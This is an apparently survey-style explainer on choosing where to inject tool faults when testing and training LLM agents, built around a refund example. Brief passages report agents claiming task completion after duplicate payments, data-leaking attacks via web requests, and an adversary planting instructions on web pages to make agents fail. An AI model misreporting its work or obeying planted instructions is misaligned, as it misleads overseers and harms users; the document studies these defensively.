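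Some of the steps may also have been verified by luck. The procedure doesn't replay each alternative repeatedly or rerun the agent's original action. If the agent had a 20% chance of success from a certain step regardless of what it did there, at least one of five replays would succeed 67% of the time. Such false positives may do little damage to training on hundreds of pairs, but they matter more to a tester who wants to know whether a particular step is critical.

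The replays used relatively few tokens because few steps reached that stage. Scoring every step took about 141 million tokens on top of those needed to generate the original runs, and the replays added about 27 million. The comparison doesn't list the tokens that the stronger model used to write the alternatives.

To adapt CSO to fault placement, a tester would start from successful runs instead of failed ones. The judge would propose tool replies that the agent seems to rely on, and the tester would corrupt each one in replay to see whether the agent fails. Because the judge may miss replies like the passage about Linda Lingle, the tester should also replay some steps the judge rejected.

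### Replaying a random subset

Meng and colleagues have a systematic way to check the steps that a filter would skip. A predictor estimates the credit for every decision, and the system replays a random subset to correct the predictor's errors. The corrected estimate is

d + (S/q)(D − d)

Here d is the predicted credit and q is the probability of replaying the decision. S is 1 if the system replays it and 0 otherwise. D is the difference between the result of continuing with the agent's action and the result of continuing with the alternative.

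Suppose the true credit is 0.30, the prediction is 0.10, and q is 0.25. Three quarters of the time, the decision isn't replayed and the estimate stays at 0.10. When it is replayed, the estimate averages 0.10 + 4 × 0.20 = 0.90. The overall average is 0.30, which matches the true credit, so the correction removes the predictor's error on average even though most decisions are never replayed.

The price is a lot of noise. If σ² is the variance of D and Δ is the true credit, the variance of the estimate is

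σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)²

If the agent's action succeeds 80% of the time and the alternative 50%, σ² is 0.41. The first term is then 1.64 and the second only 0.12. Nearly all the noise comes from chance in the two continuations, which a better predictor can't reduce. The standard deviation is about 1.3, more than four times the credit being measured.

Such noise can average out over the thousands of decisions in training, but a tester needs a reliable answer at each step. To get a standard error of 0.1 at one step in this example, the tester would need about 44 replayed pairs with the random design and 41 with ordinary replay, so the predictor saves no replays there. It is more useful for estimating the average effect of a class of steps, such as all the order lookups in a thousand refund runs.

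Meng and colleagues used the corrected credits to train a 7-billion-parameter agent to find both the right answer and all the evidence for it. The agent did both for 56.7% of HotpotQA questions and 36.8% of questions from MuSiQue, a similar test. A baseline with the same access to replays scored 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points lower. It trained a scoring model on the replays and used the model's scores without the random-sampling correction. This is good evidence that the correction helps training, although the effect of any single update remained uncertain.

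They also checked the accuracy of the credits in a small artificial environment, where they could calculate the true values by following every possible future. The predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116. Adding replays reduced this to 0.067 when the system favored decisions that took little compute to replay, were hard to predict and were likely to affect training. Spreading the replays evenly gave a slightly smaller error of 0.065. The targeted replays did better only on the measure they were designed for, the error in the training update, which they reduced by about 7%. A tester who wants accurate credits but isn't training the agent on them would therefore have done just as well by choosing decisions to replay uniformly at random.

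## Commit points before writes, payments and deletions

Measuring a step's importance by replay can take dozens of runs per action. With tool-using agents, the tester can also get a clue from the tool call itself, with almost no computation. In Pong, an upward move of the paddle looks the same whether or not the point depends on it. The refund agent, however, has to name a tool and fill in its arguments before anything happens, so the tester can tell a call that only looks up an order from one that refunds $40 before either runs.

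A mutating step is a step that changes the environment, such as a write, a payment or a deletion. Its commit point is the moment the change takes effect. In the refund run, the mutating steps are 6, 7 and 8, where the agent pays Maria, emails her and closes her ticket.

### Cutting back the transcript but not the world

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate what an agent knows from what it has changed. A developer can always cut the transcript back to an earlier step, but this doesn't reverse the agent's effects on the world. Some effects can be reversed exactly, some can only be compensated for, such as by sending a correction after a mistaken email, and some can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

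Suppose Maria writes during the run that she would rather have a new lamp than a refund. Before the agent pays the refund at step 6, it can change its plan and lose only a little work. After step 6, deleting the payment from the transcript would make things worse, because the shop would still have paid $40 and the agent would no longer have a record of it.

Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for such changes of mind. The agent looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact inverse. It compensates for that action and those that followed, then continues from just before it. In tests with simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting again and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps. The agent has to know the class of every action, and the researchers had assigned these classes in advance.

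### Mutating steps and failure in SABER

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, tested whether failures are linked to mutating steps. They analyzed runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. For each run, they counted the mutating actions M and the non-mutating actions N, and compared both with a successful reference run for the same task:

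d_mut = |M(run) − M(reference)|

d_non = |N(run) − N(reference)|

If the reference run for Maria's refund has three mutating calls and four lookups, a run with one extra payment and two extra searches has a mutating distance of 1 and a non-mutating distance of 2.

A logistic regression then estimated how the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) change with each distance while the other stays the same.

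| Model | Domain | Runs | Cut in odds per mutating mismatch | Cut in odds per non-mutating mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 690 | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 345 | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 690 | 92% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 297 | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 297 | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 297 | 96% | 19% |

All six mutating effects were statistically significant, compared with three of the six non-mutating ones. (The paper's abstract and introduction appear to swap the two domains, so the figures here follow its table of results.)

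Cutting the odds of success by a given percentage cuts the chance of success by a smaller percentage. For a run with an 80% chance of success, one mutating mismatch would lower that chance to 64% for Qwen on Retail and to 14% for Claude on Airline. The largest effect of a non-mutating mismatch would lower it from 80% to 76%.

Mutating steps made up 14% to 18% of all steps. In a 30-step run, a tester who considered only these steps would have four or five candidates for placing a fault.

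### How much of the result is built in

The distances don't depend on what the calls contain. A refund agent that pays $80 instead of $40 makes the same number of calls as the reference run, so its mutating distance is 0. An agent that correctly pays $20 twice has a distance of 1. An agent that pays twice and forgets the email also has a distance of 0, because the two errors cancel out.

The scoring of τ-bench is a bigger problem. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compares the database at the end of a run with the correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. A run fails if a write is missing, or if an extra write changes the database and no later step reverses it. An extra lookup can't fail the run by itself because it can't change the database. The scoring rule therefore guarantees part of the link between mutating mismatches and failure.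 *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that this kind of scoring also doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction, so an agent isn't penalized for annoying customers with needless searches.

The data are also observational. Suppose the refund agent misreads the returns policy at step 4, decides that Maria is too late, and skips the payment. The run is one payment short, but the agent made its mistake at the reading step. Harder tasks may also need more writes, which gives the agent more chances both to make the wrong number of them and to fail.

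Cuadron and colleagues define a decisive deviation as the earliest difference between a failed run and a successful one. They don't replay the run to check that this difference caused the failure. If the agent in a failed run finds Maria's order by date instead of through her customer record, and later pays $80, the harmless search counts as the decisive deviation.

Errors in the benchmark can add to the association. Cuadron and colleagues found enough errors to limit scores to about 70% on Airline and 92% on Retail. In one task, the answer key included a $150 certificate that the airline's rules forbade. An agent that followed the rules would make one fewer write than the key required and would fail. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, after removing those with wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and similar faults.

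Cuadron and colleagues provide better evidence with a safeguard that, before each mutating step, reminds the agent of the rules and asks the simulated user to confirm the action. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen's success rate was 58.0% with neither measure, 68.0% with reminders, 68.7% with confirmation and 78.7% with both. On the corrected retail tasks, it rose from 66.9% to about 81% with either measure alone and to 77.7% with both.

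So intervening before writes helps. But the experiment didn't test the same reminders before randomly chosen steps, so it doesn't establish that writes are the best place to intervene. Confirmation also gives the agent information, since the simulated user knows what the customer wants.

### Grading calls by how far they can be undone

A simple division into reads and writes puts closing a ticket in the same class as sending money. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use five reversibility classes to grade 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The last column of the table applies these classes to the refund task.

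| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | 333 | Looking up the order |
| R1 | The agent restores a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | 31 | Closing the ticket |
| R2 | A further action makes up for the change at a known, limited cost | 18 | Paying $20 too little |
| R3 | Another person or an outside process has to help, or the effort has no clear limit | 39 | Paying $40 too much |
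| R4 | Nothing can recover or make up for the change | 115 | Emailing Maria |

The top class, R4, contains more than half of the tools that change anything. A tester can have these grades before the agent starts because, unlike precedence and reachability, they need no recorded runs or map of states.

Many tools come with hints from their developers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two. The hint differed from the assigned class for 118 tools. It was stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Ten tools in R4 even had a read-only hint.

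It isn't clear which side is right, because the classes are drafts that the researchers wrote with help from AI. One researcher reviewed a sample, also with AI help, and 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft. Nearly all the others were higher than the draft, often because the review made different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

The hints agreed with the draft on 92% of the tools in R0 but only 47% of the rest. A tester can therefore trust the distinction between reading and writing more than the finer grades.

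### When arguments and later events change the class

The refund examples in R2 and R3 use the same tool with different amounts. The call shows the amount, but the tester needs the correct answer for the task to know whether that amount is too high or too low.

Other arguments can turn a read into a write. One browser tool in the sample searches a page but also has an option to save its output to a file. The AI assistant overlooked this option and proposed R0. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

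Whether a call can be undone also depends on the state of the world when it runs. A commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, is in R1 because a "soft reset" normally undoes it. When Waghmare and Sufi committed in the middle of a merge, the soft reset restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had committed after the agent, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's.

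Undoing an agent's action can be harmful if someone has since built on it. In one test, an agent created a database table, somebody else added a row, and the undo deleted the table along with that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a tester who checks only whether the original state has returned would count this as a perfect recovery.

Even closing a browser tab doesn't always belong to the same class. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests to probe particular claims, so the results show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

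### Searching for an inverse action

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, grade a call by searching for actions that would undo it. For each domain, a person first writes down how each mutating tool can be reversed, and gives each entry a weight w between 0 and 1 for how certain it is. The score depends on the kind of reversal:

- w if another tool is an exact inverse
- w if an inverse exists under a condition that currently holds, and 0 if the condition doesn't hold
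- w × (1 − loss) if another action only compensates for the call
- 0 if the call uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system

Suppose the payment service lets the agent cancel a refund within an hour, and the entry has a weight of 0.99. The refund then scores 0.99 during that hour and 0 afterwards. If canceling instead counts as compensation with a loss of 0.10 and a weight of 0.95, the score is 0.855. A sequence of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a refund followed by an email scores 0. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

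Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with six models in three domains. Average reward rose in eight of the 18 model-domain combinations. On airline tasks, the four models with the lowest scores gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two lost 0.07 and 0.12. On retail tasks, the reward of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked it 150 times from returning delivered items, which customers often want.

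Even the gains may not have come from the search for inverses. In one variant, POLAR could use only exact inverses. The airline domain had none, so POLAR blocked almost every write there. That variant gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Refusing to write can be enough when the customer asks for something the rules forbid.

Like other measures of irreversibility, this one gives a correct refund the same score as a wrong one. A tester can still use the search to find writes that can't be undone, where a mistake will do lasting harm unless the agent catches it before the write.

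### Three faults around one payment

Once the tester knows which call commits the refund, a fault can come just before it, in place of it, or just after it.

| Fault | Money moved | What the agent sees | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale amount before the call | None yet | A normal reply with an old price | Paying the wrong sum |
| Clean rejection of the call | None | An error that rules out a payment | Giving up, or repeating a call that can't succeed |
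| Confirmation lost after the call | $40 | A timeout | Paying a second $40 |

Suppose the agent checks the price again before issuing the refund, and an outdated page shows the pre-sale price of $50. The agent refunds $50 instead of $40. The payment service may carry out the refund if the call contains only an order number and an amount. If the call also includes the price the agent relied on, the service can compare it with the current price and reject the call.

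*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured a similar difference in code editing, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. When the file had shifted by one line since it was last read, edits that gave line numbers corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace never changed the wrong place, as long as the editing program refused ambiguous matches. These edits often failed, but the agent could see the failure and try again. A tester who wants a stale value to cause harm should therefore look for a write that doesn't check the agent's information against the current state.

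**A clean rejection.** Here the payment service refuses the call and no money moves, so nobody has to repair anything. The fault tests what the agent does next, which depends heavily on the wording of the refusal. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes agents whose write was blocked because the data had changed, in cases where trying again was never safe. Four groups received different information:

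| Information after the block | Agents that tried to commit again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

The system kept enforcing its checks in every group, so the figures measure how often the agents tried, not how much damage they did. A tester who compares rejections at different steps should word them all the same way, or the wording may explain any difference in the results.

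The payment service sends Maria $40, but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent gets the same timeout it would get if no money had been sent. If it pays again, Maria receives $80 in total.

This fault creates a decision that doesn't exist in a normal run. After the timeout, checking the payment record might succeed 95% of the time, while paying again always gives Maria the wrong sum. The value spread is then 0.95, but a tester who computed scores only from runs without faults would miss it.

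### How often agents repeat a write

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured what agents do after such failures. The study used six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and recorded every change that took effect. Each task included an instruction to perform every action exactly once. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent's write took effect more than once.

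| What really happened | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The write took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The write took effect, but the service reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| The write took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the write twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

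The frontier models did well after a lost reply because they usually checked whether the write had gone through before retrying. This check failed when the original request was still on its way. The agent found no write and sent a second request, and both took effect.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate payment, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A tester therefore has to check the payment records rather than rely on the agent's report.

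Software between the agent and the service can also affect the result. When Li added a layer that automatically retried failed calls, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Such a layer can repeat the payment before the agent learns of the timeout, so the test may not measure the agent's judgment at all.

### Why checking first is not always enough

Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result instead of paying again. Without a key, the agent has to find out what happened to the first request. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that an empty payment record fits three situations. The table applies their analysis to Maria's refund and shows how much she ends up with.

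| Agent's next move | Payment failed | Payment still in progress | Payment made, record out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay again with the same key | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Pay again without a valid key | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Wait or report that the result is uncertain | $0 | $40 | $40 |

Paying again without a valid key gives the right result if the first payment failed. A tester who looks only at that outcome would reward a reckless decision. *RetryBench* instead judges each decision against all three situations.

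Li proves that no amount of checking solves the problem when a payment can arrive arbitrarily late. If the original payment failed, the agent must eventually pay again, or Maria will never get her money. Suppose the agent pays again after ten minutes with no sign of the original payment. If that payment was just slow and arrives after an hour, the agent will have seen the same thing during those ten minutes and paid again, so Maria will be paid twice.

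Waiting longer helps only if the delay has a known limit. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour produced exactly one result per write in 84% of runs, and runs averaged about 50 minutes. With keys available for every write, agents achieved this in 92% of runs, in less than a minute.

This explains why two results disagree. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that a program that checks before retrying significantly reduced duplicates in every setting tested. In Li's tests, a similar program with more safeguards eliminated duplicates after lost replies, but when the write took effect late, the duplicate rate was 68% with the program and 61% without it.

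An agent may fail to use the right key even when it is available. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 40 of 40 decisions when no other key was shown, and in 117 of 120 in a follow-up. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the right one in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna reused the right one in 39 of 40. Two related models, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes in this test. The results cover single decisions on four software tasks, but they show that a small change to a prompt can determine whether a retry is safe.

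When choosing where to place a fault, the details of the service can matter more than how serious the write seems. In Li's simulation, repeating a refund has no further effect, and new charges accept an idempotency key. Emails have neither protection, and a sent email takes two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. A lost confirmation would therefore be more likely to cause a duplicate at step 7, the email to Maria, than at step 6, the payment.

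### Decisive steps that only read

When an agent checks a record after a timeout, the result of that read often decides the run's outcome. Li studied agents that lost a reply and then checked the record before writing again. These agents created a duplicate in 13.4% of cases when the record could be out of date and in 0.8% when it was always current.

An unreliable record can be worse than none. Across four kinds of failure in which the write had taken effect or later would, frontier models duplicated 31% of writes when they could check only through a delayed record. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator, and they duplicated 13%.

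What an agent reads can also determine whether it should write at all. In one task corrected by Cuadron and colleagues, an airline customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The rules therefore allow no compensation, and the corrected solution consists of two lookups. If a false reply made the booking look canceled, the agent might wrongly issue a certificate. The task is also a counterexample to their observation that every successful run in their benchmarks needs at least one mutating action.

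Some tasks have no writes, so a flag for mutating steps gives every step in them the same score. The search agent that needed Linda Lingle's name to continue made no writes, but whether it found the answer could depend on the passage with her name.

A read can also do harm directly, because a request for a web page can carry private data in its address. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule that required approval before every write caught 18. Their own rule also required approval before a web request if the agent had read data earlier in the session, unless the destination was on an approved list. It caught all 29 and added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. Catching the other 11 attacks depended on treating web requests as possible leaks, so a tester who examined only writes would have missed them.

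## Turning a score into a place for the fault

A score ranks the steps of a run, but the tester still has to decide which steps get a fault and how often. One procedure combines cheap clues from the tool calls with the more expensive evidence from replay:

1. Record several clean runs of the task.
2. List the tool calls where a fault could go.
3. Discard any fault that can't reach a decision the agent still has to make.
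4. Score the rest cheaply, by the type of tool and by how much the fault unsettles the agent.
5. Replay the few with the highest scores, with and without the fault.
6. Draw the positions at random from a mixture of the scores and a uniform distribution.

### From eight steps to six candidates

The fault-free runs show which calls the agent makes and how often it succeeds. One run isn't enough, because Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

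A tester should identify a call by its tool and its order among that tool's calls, such as "the first order lookup", rather than by step number, because one extra search changes the number of every later step. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, specify faults this way. Their software records the tools' replies during a clean run, then runs the agent again with the same replies except for one. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the record, the software sends it to the real tool.

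A fault placed on a call that appears in only some of the clean runs will often not fire. Two of Kraishan's faults could fire only on calls to a particular tool, and they fired in only 71% and 74% of trials, even though the tool came from the task's reference solution.

In the refund run, every step except the calculation at step 5 calls a tool. If the run ends as soon as the ticket closes, the agent never reads the reply to step 8, so the tester discards that call. The tester then chooses one fault for each of the six remaining calls, ruling out any timeout that an automatic retry would hide from the agent.

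### A cheap score and a few replays

The loss from a changed choice can't exceed the value spread times the shift in the agent's action probabilities. A score that is easy to compute can imitate this product, using the type of tool as a proxy for the spread. This proxy, called the stakes, is 1 for a write, or for a read that supplies something a write needs, and 0.3 for any other read.

To estimate the shift, the tester puts the false reply into a recorded transcript and has the agent repeatedly make the decision that depends on it. For a false price, that decision is the sum at step 5. The tester then does the same with the true reply and compares the answers. This takes a few calls to the model instead of whole runs. The tester couldn't estimate the shift from the agent's uncertainty after the true reply alone.

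The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Fault | Stakes × shift | Loss in replay | Chance in first draw | Runs with this fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ticket text cut short | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.04 (estimate) | 7% | 16% |
| 2: customer search times out once | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.11 (estimate) | 10.5% | 24% |
| 3: order record shows $20 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.75 | 42.5% | 72% |
| 4: returns policy out of date | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.40 | 25% | 52% |
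| 6: payment confirmation lost | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.10 | 10% | 23% |
| 7: email confirmation lost | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.00 | 5% | 12% |

The tester replays each of the four highest-scoring faults with 20 continuations that include the fault and 20 that don't, for a total of 160. The success rate falls from 19 of 20 without a fault to 4 of 20 with the false price, a loss of 0.75.

The low-compute score is far too high for the two lost confirmations. After a lost payment confirmation, the agent's next move changes completely, from emailing Maria to checking the payment record, but checking is the right thing to do. With this fault, 17 of 20 runs succeed, compared with 19 of 20 without it, and the difference could easily be chance. Losing the email confirmation leads the agent to email Maria again, which doesn't make the task fail.

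The tester can estimate the loss for each of the two faults without replays by scaling the score that needs no replays. For the four replayed faults, the losses add up to 1.25 and these scores add up to 3.5, a ratio of about 0.36. Multiplying the other two faults' scores by this ratio gives estimated losses of 0.11 and 0.04.

### Drawing two faults per run

Suppose 70% of the draw follows the losses and 30% is uniform:

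chance = 0.7 × (loss / total loss) + 0.3 × (1/6)

The losses in the table add up to 1.40, so each fault's chance of being chosen first is half its loss plus 0.05. To choose the second fault, the tester removes the first from the list and scales up the remaining chances. The false price then appears in 72% of runs, compared with 33% under uniform placement.

Two faults can interfere with each other. About a third of runs would contain both the false price and the outdated policy. Either one alone usually makes the refund wrong, so the other adds little. They can also cancel out. If the false price were $80, a policy that allows half the price would bring the refund back to the correct $40. One fault can also stop another from firing, since an agent that wrongly refuses the refund never reaches the payment. The tester should log which faults fired, and either replay the common pairs or exclude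 pairs that affect the same calculation.

### Why the worst step should not get every fault

If every training run contained the false price at step 3, the agent could succeed by always ignoring the order record and taking the price from the payment record. It would learn where to expect the fault but not how to detect it, and it would have no practice with other faults, such as an outdated policy or a lost confirmation. RICE led to similar overfitting when it restarted training only from critical states.

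The uniform part of the mixture gives every call some chance of a fault. The agent also needs runs without faults, or it will learn that every run contains a false reply. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on groups of runs where most are clean and a few contain faults.

The uniform part also lets the tester estimate the failure rate under uniform placement. If each run has one fault, the tester can weight its result by the uniform chance divided by the chance actually used. A run with the false price gets a weight of 0.39, and one with the lost email confirmation gets 3.3. The weighted average is the estimate, which the tester can compare with results from random tests. Without the uniform part, some faults might have no chance of selection, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

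Scores also go out of date as the agent learns. If it starts comparing the order record with the payment record, the loss from the false price might fall from 0.75 to 0.10. The old scores would still give that fault 42.5% of first draws, while new scores would cut its share to 14% and raise the outdated policy's share to 42%.

In *DeliveryGym*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to work as a courier in simulated cities. After every 200 training runs, they update their targets by measuring how often the agent fails at each of three skills. As in the refund example, they devote 70% of practice to the targets and 30% to the usual range of tasks. They don't compare this split with others, so 70% is only a reasonable starting point.

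### How current tests choose the place

Most fault-injection tests don't score steps. Gupta, for example, places faults at random, and the medium setting gives each call a 17.5% chance of a fault. The seven tool calls in the refund run would get 1.2 faults on average, but 26% of runs would get none. Only 15% of the faults at this setting are stale data, so a stale reply would hit the order lookup in about one run in 38. The published procedure also returns a timeout without running the tool, so it never produces a case where the payment goes through but the agent gets no confirmation.

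Gupta concludes that rate limits, where a service refuses calls because it has received too many, do the most damage. With only rate limits, 93.75% of runs succeeded, compared with 98.75% with only timeouts. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four runs. The faults were placed at random, so their placement may explain some of that difference.

Kraishan's faults can fire once the agent reaches the step equal to half the number of user turns, rounded down. An agent often makes several calls per turn, so the faults came early. The median fault hit step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of seven calls. The median was step 2 for timeouts and corrupted values, and step 5 for missing tools and renamed parameters.

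Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9% compared with 63.3% for clean runs. A renamed parameter occurred equally late and did no clear harm, so the late position alone can't explain the drop. The comparison between missing tools and timeouts is harder to interpret because the faults differ in both type and position.

Other researchers choose by the type of hazard. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) build five types into the tools, including changed specifications and conflicting sources. The best of 12 models solved only 51.3% of the tasks, although every task still had a route to the right answer. Mazumder and Lia let the user pick which call gets the fault, and supply 120 prepared scenarios with 12 types of fault. On average, their five agents passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten scenarios for each type of tool failure, such as a timeout, but only 4.2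 to 5.2 for each type of silent data fault, such as a stale value. A score that rates only the step would miss this difference, so the refund table rates a particular fault at each call.

Training methods make similar choices. Dong and colleagues decide at random whether to corrupt each tool reply. They model their faults on 24,510 real error messages and balance eight types so that the agent sees enough of the rare ones. *PALADIN* (2025) inserts faults from seven classes of error and has a stronger model write the recovery. Kraishan reports that this raised recovery from 23.75% to 89.86%. Faults can therefore be very useful in training even when they aren't targeted at particular steps, so a criticality score has to do better than untargeted placement.

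### What the agent can still find out

The same fault at the same step can test different abilities, depending on what the agent sees afterwards. He et al. demonstrate this with a tool that reports a flight change as successful but leaves the reservation as it was. The agent can discover the error by reading the reservation, but it needs to do so before it relies on the change, for example by telling the customer that everything is done.

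GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation first in all 29 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Terra saw it too late in 20 of 25 runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30 runs. Across five agents, 101 of 141 runs relied on the false report. In 17 of these, the agent had already seen the contradicting evidence, so only these 17 can be described as ignoring it. In the other 84, the agent either saw the evidence afterwards (27 runs) or never saw it (57 runs).

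A small change to the interface can also change the result. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again, the number that did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. A high replay loss may therefore reflect the prompts around a step as much as the step itself.

Before training an agent on a fault, a tester should check that the agent has some way to discover it. Ranking faults by damage favors those that no agent could detect, and an agent can learn little from these except general suspicion. He et al. accept a fault only if some permitted sequence of calls can expose it before the agent uses the false information. Tian et al. and Dong et al. similarly keep only tasks that give the agent a way to recover.

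This check requires more than a difference between two records. If the order record lists a lamp at $20 and the shop's catalog lists it at $40, the two don't contradict each other, because Maria may have bought the lamps in a sale. He et al. exclude comparisons of order and catalog prices for the same reason. A payment record showing that she paid $80 for two lamps would show that the $20 price is false.

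Agents may miss a fault even when the evidence of it is clear. Another fault moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, but the agents accepted the false one in all 149 runs.

He and colleagues also distinguish between preventing an error, revising it, and repairing its effects. The agent no longer stood by the false report at the end of 26 of the 27 runs in which the evidence came late, but it still stood by the report at the end of 14 of the 17 runs in which the evidence came early. In the refund task, a tester should record separately whether the agent paid Maria the right sum, whether it later admitted a mistake, and whether it corrected the payment, since it could admit the mistake without correcting the payment.

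### Do targeted faults do more damage?

Faults placed using a criticality score might do more damage than random ones, and training on them might make an agent more robust. Evidence that they do more damage doesn't establish that training on them improves robustness.

To test the first claim, a tester would keep the agent fixed and run the same tasks under three conditions: no faults, targeted faults, and the same faults in equal number placed at random. If the targeted condition puts a stale value in the order record, the control should put a stale value in a randomly chosen read. Otherwise the conditions would differ in fault type as well as position. The criticality scores should come from separate runs, so that a chance failure doesn't count both in a step's score and in the test of that score.

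The main comparison should include runs in which the fault never fired. Kraishan excluded these, which makes sense for studying how agents react to a fault. But targeting can place the fault at calls the agent nearly always makes, and excluding these runs would hide that advantage.

If success falls to 80% with random faults and 65% with targeted ones, the tester needs about 135 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester needs more runs if many of them come from the same few tasks.

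Computing the scores takes 160 replays. With one fault per run, the mixture in the refund table lowers the chance of success by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.23 for uniform placement, so it produces 21 more failures per 100 runs. But if the tester had used those replays to test random faults instead, they would have produced about 37 failures. Ignoring the failures seen during the scoring replays, the mixture makes up for those 37 only after nearly 180 test runs. The scores are hard to justify for a single ticket, but could be worthwhile if they apply to hundreds of similar refunds.

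### Does training on them make agents more robust?

To test the second claim, a developer would train copies of the same agent under four conditions:

- clean runs only
- faults at random positions
- faults at positions drawn from the mixture
- faults drawn from the same mixture after shuffling the scores among the calls

The last condition concentrates the faults as much as the score-based condition does, but on arbitrary steps. If it works equally well, the scores contribute nothing. The three conditions with faults need the same types and number of faults, and all four need the same number of training runs and several repetitions. The comparison should also include the computing used to calculate the scores.

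The test should use new tasks and include clean runs, runs with random faults and runs with targeted faults. An agent trained on targeted faults has an unfair advantage if the test contains only those. If it does better on targeted faults but not on random ones, it has probably learned where to expect faults.

The most damaging fault may also be a poor one to learn from. Many reinforcement learning methods run the same task several times and learn from the differences in reward, so they learn nothing when every run in the group has the same result. With the outdated policy, the refund agent succeeds 55% of the time, and all runs in a group of eight have the same result only 1% of the time. With the false price, it succeeds 20% of the time, and all eight runs fail in 17% of groups. If a fault cut success to 5%, all eight would fail in 66% of groups. The outdated policy may therefore be better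 for training, even though the false price does more damage.

### The closest evidence so far

A limited search found no study that trains language-model agents on tool faults placed by a criticality score. Some studies do target an agent's weaknesses in training. For example, *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a training loop that looks for recurring errors in an agent's failed runs and generates new tasks around them, but the loop targets patterns of error rather than individual steps.

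DeliveryGym has the most useful control. Kang and colleagues compared practice aimed at the courier agent's current weaknesses with practice aimed at random targets, keeping the share of targeted practice the same. After 100 training updates, the agent with adaptive targets earned 14% more per shift than the one with random targets, and 10% more than one whose targets stayed fixed on its initial weaknesses. The fixed targets therefore beat the random ones by only about 4%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping the targets up to date. The results come from three runs. They are evidence about which skills to practice, such as finding a detour or combining several orders, and don't show that anyone can pick the right step within a run.

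*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training on chosen steps, but it uses planted instructions instead of tool faults. A second model, the adversary, writes an instruction to plant on a web page and chooses the step at which it appears. The system then replays the agent's successful clean runs with the instruction added, and the adversary's reward is the share of those runs that now fail. If the agent succeeded in four clean runs and three of them fail in replay, the reward is 0.75. The adversary loses some of this reward if its proposals are too similar, and the agent continues to train on older attacks. Both measures make the attacks harder to predict.

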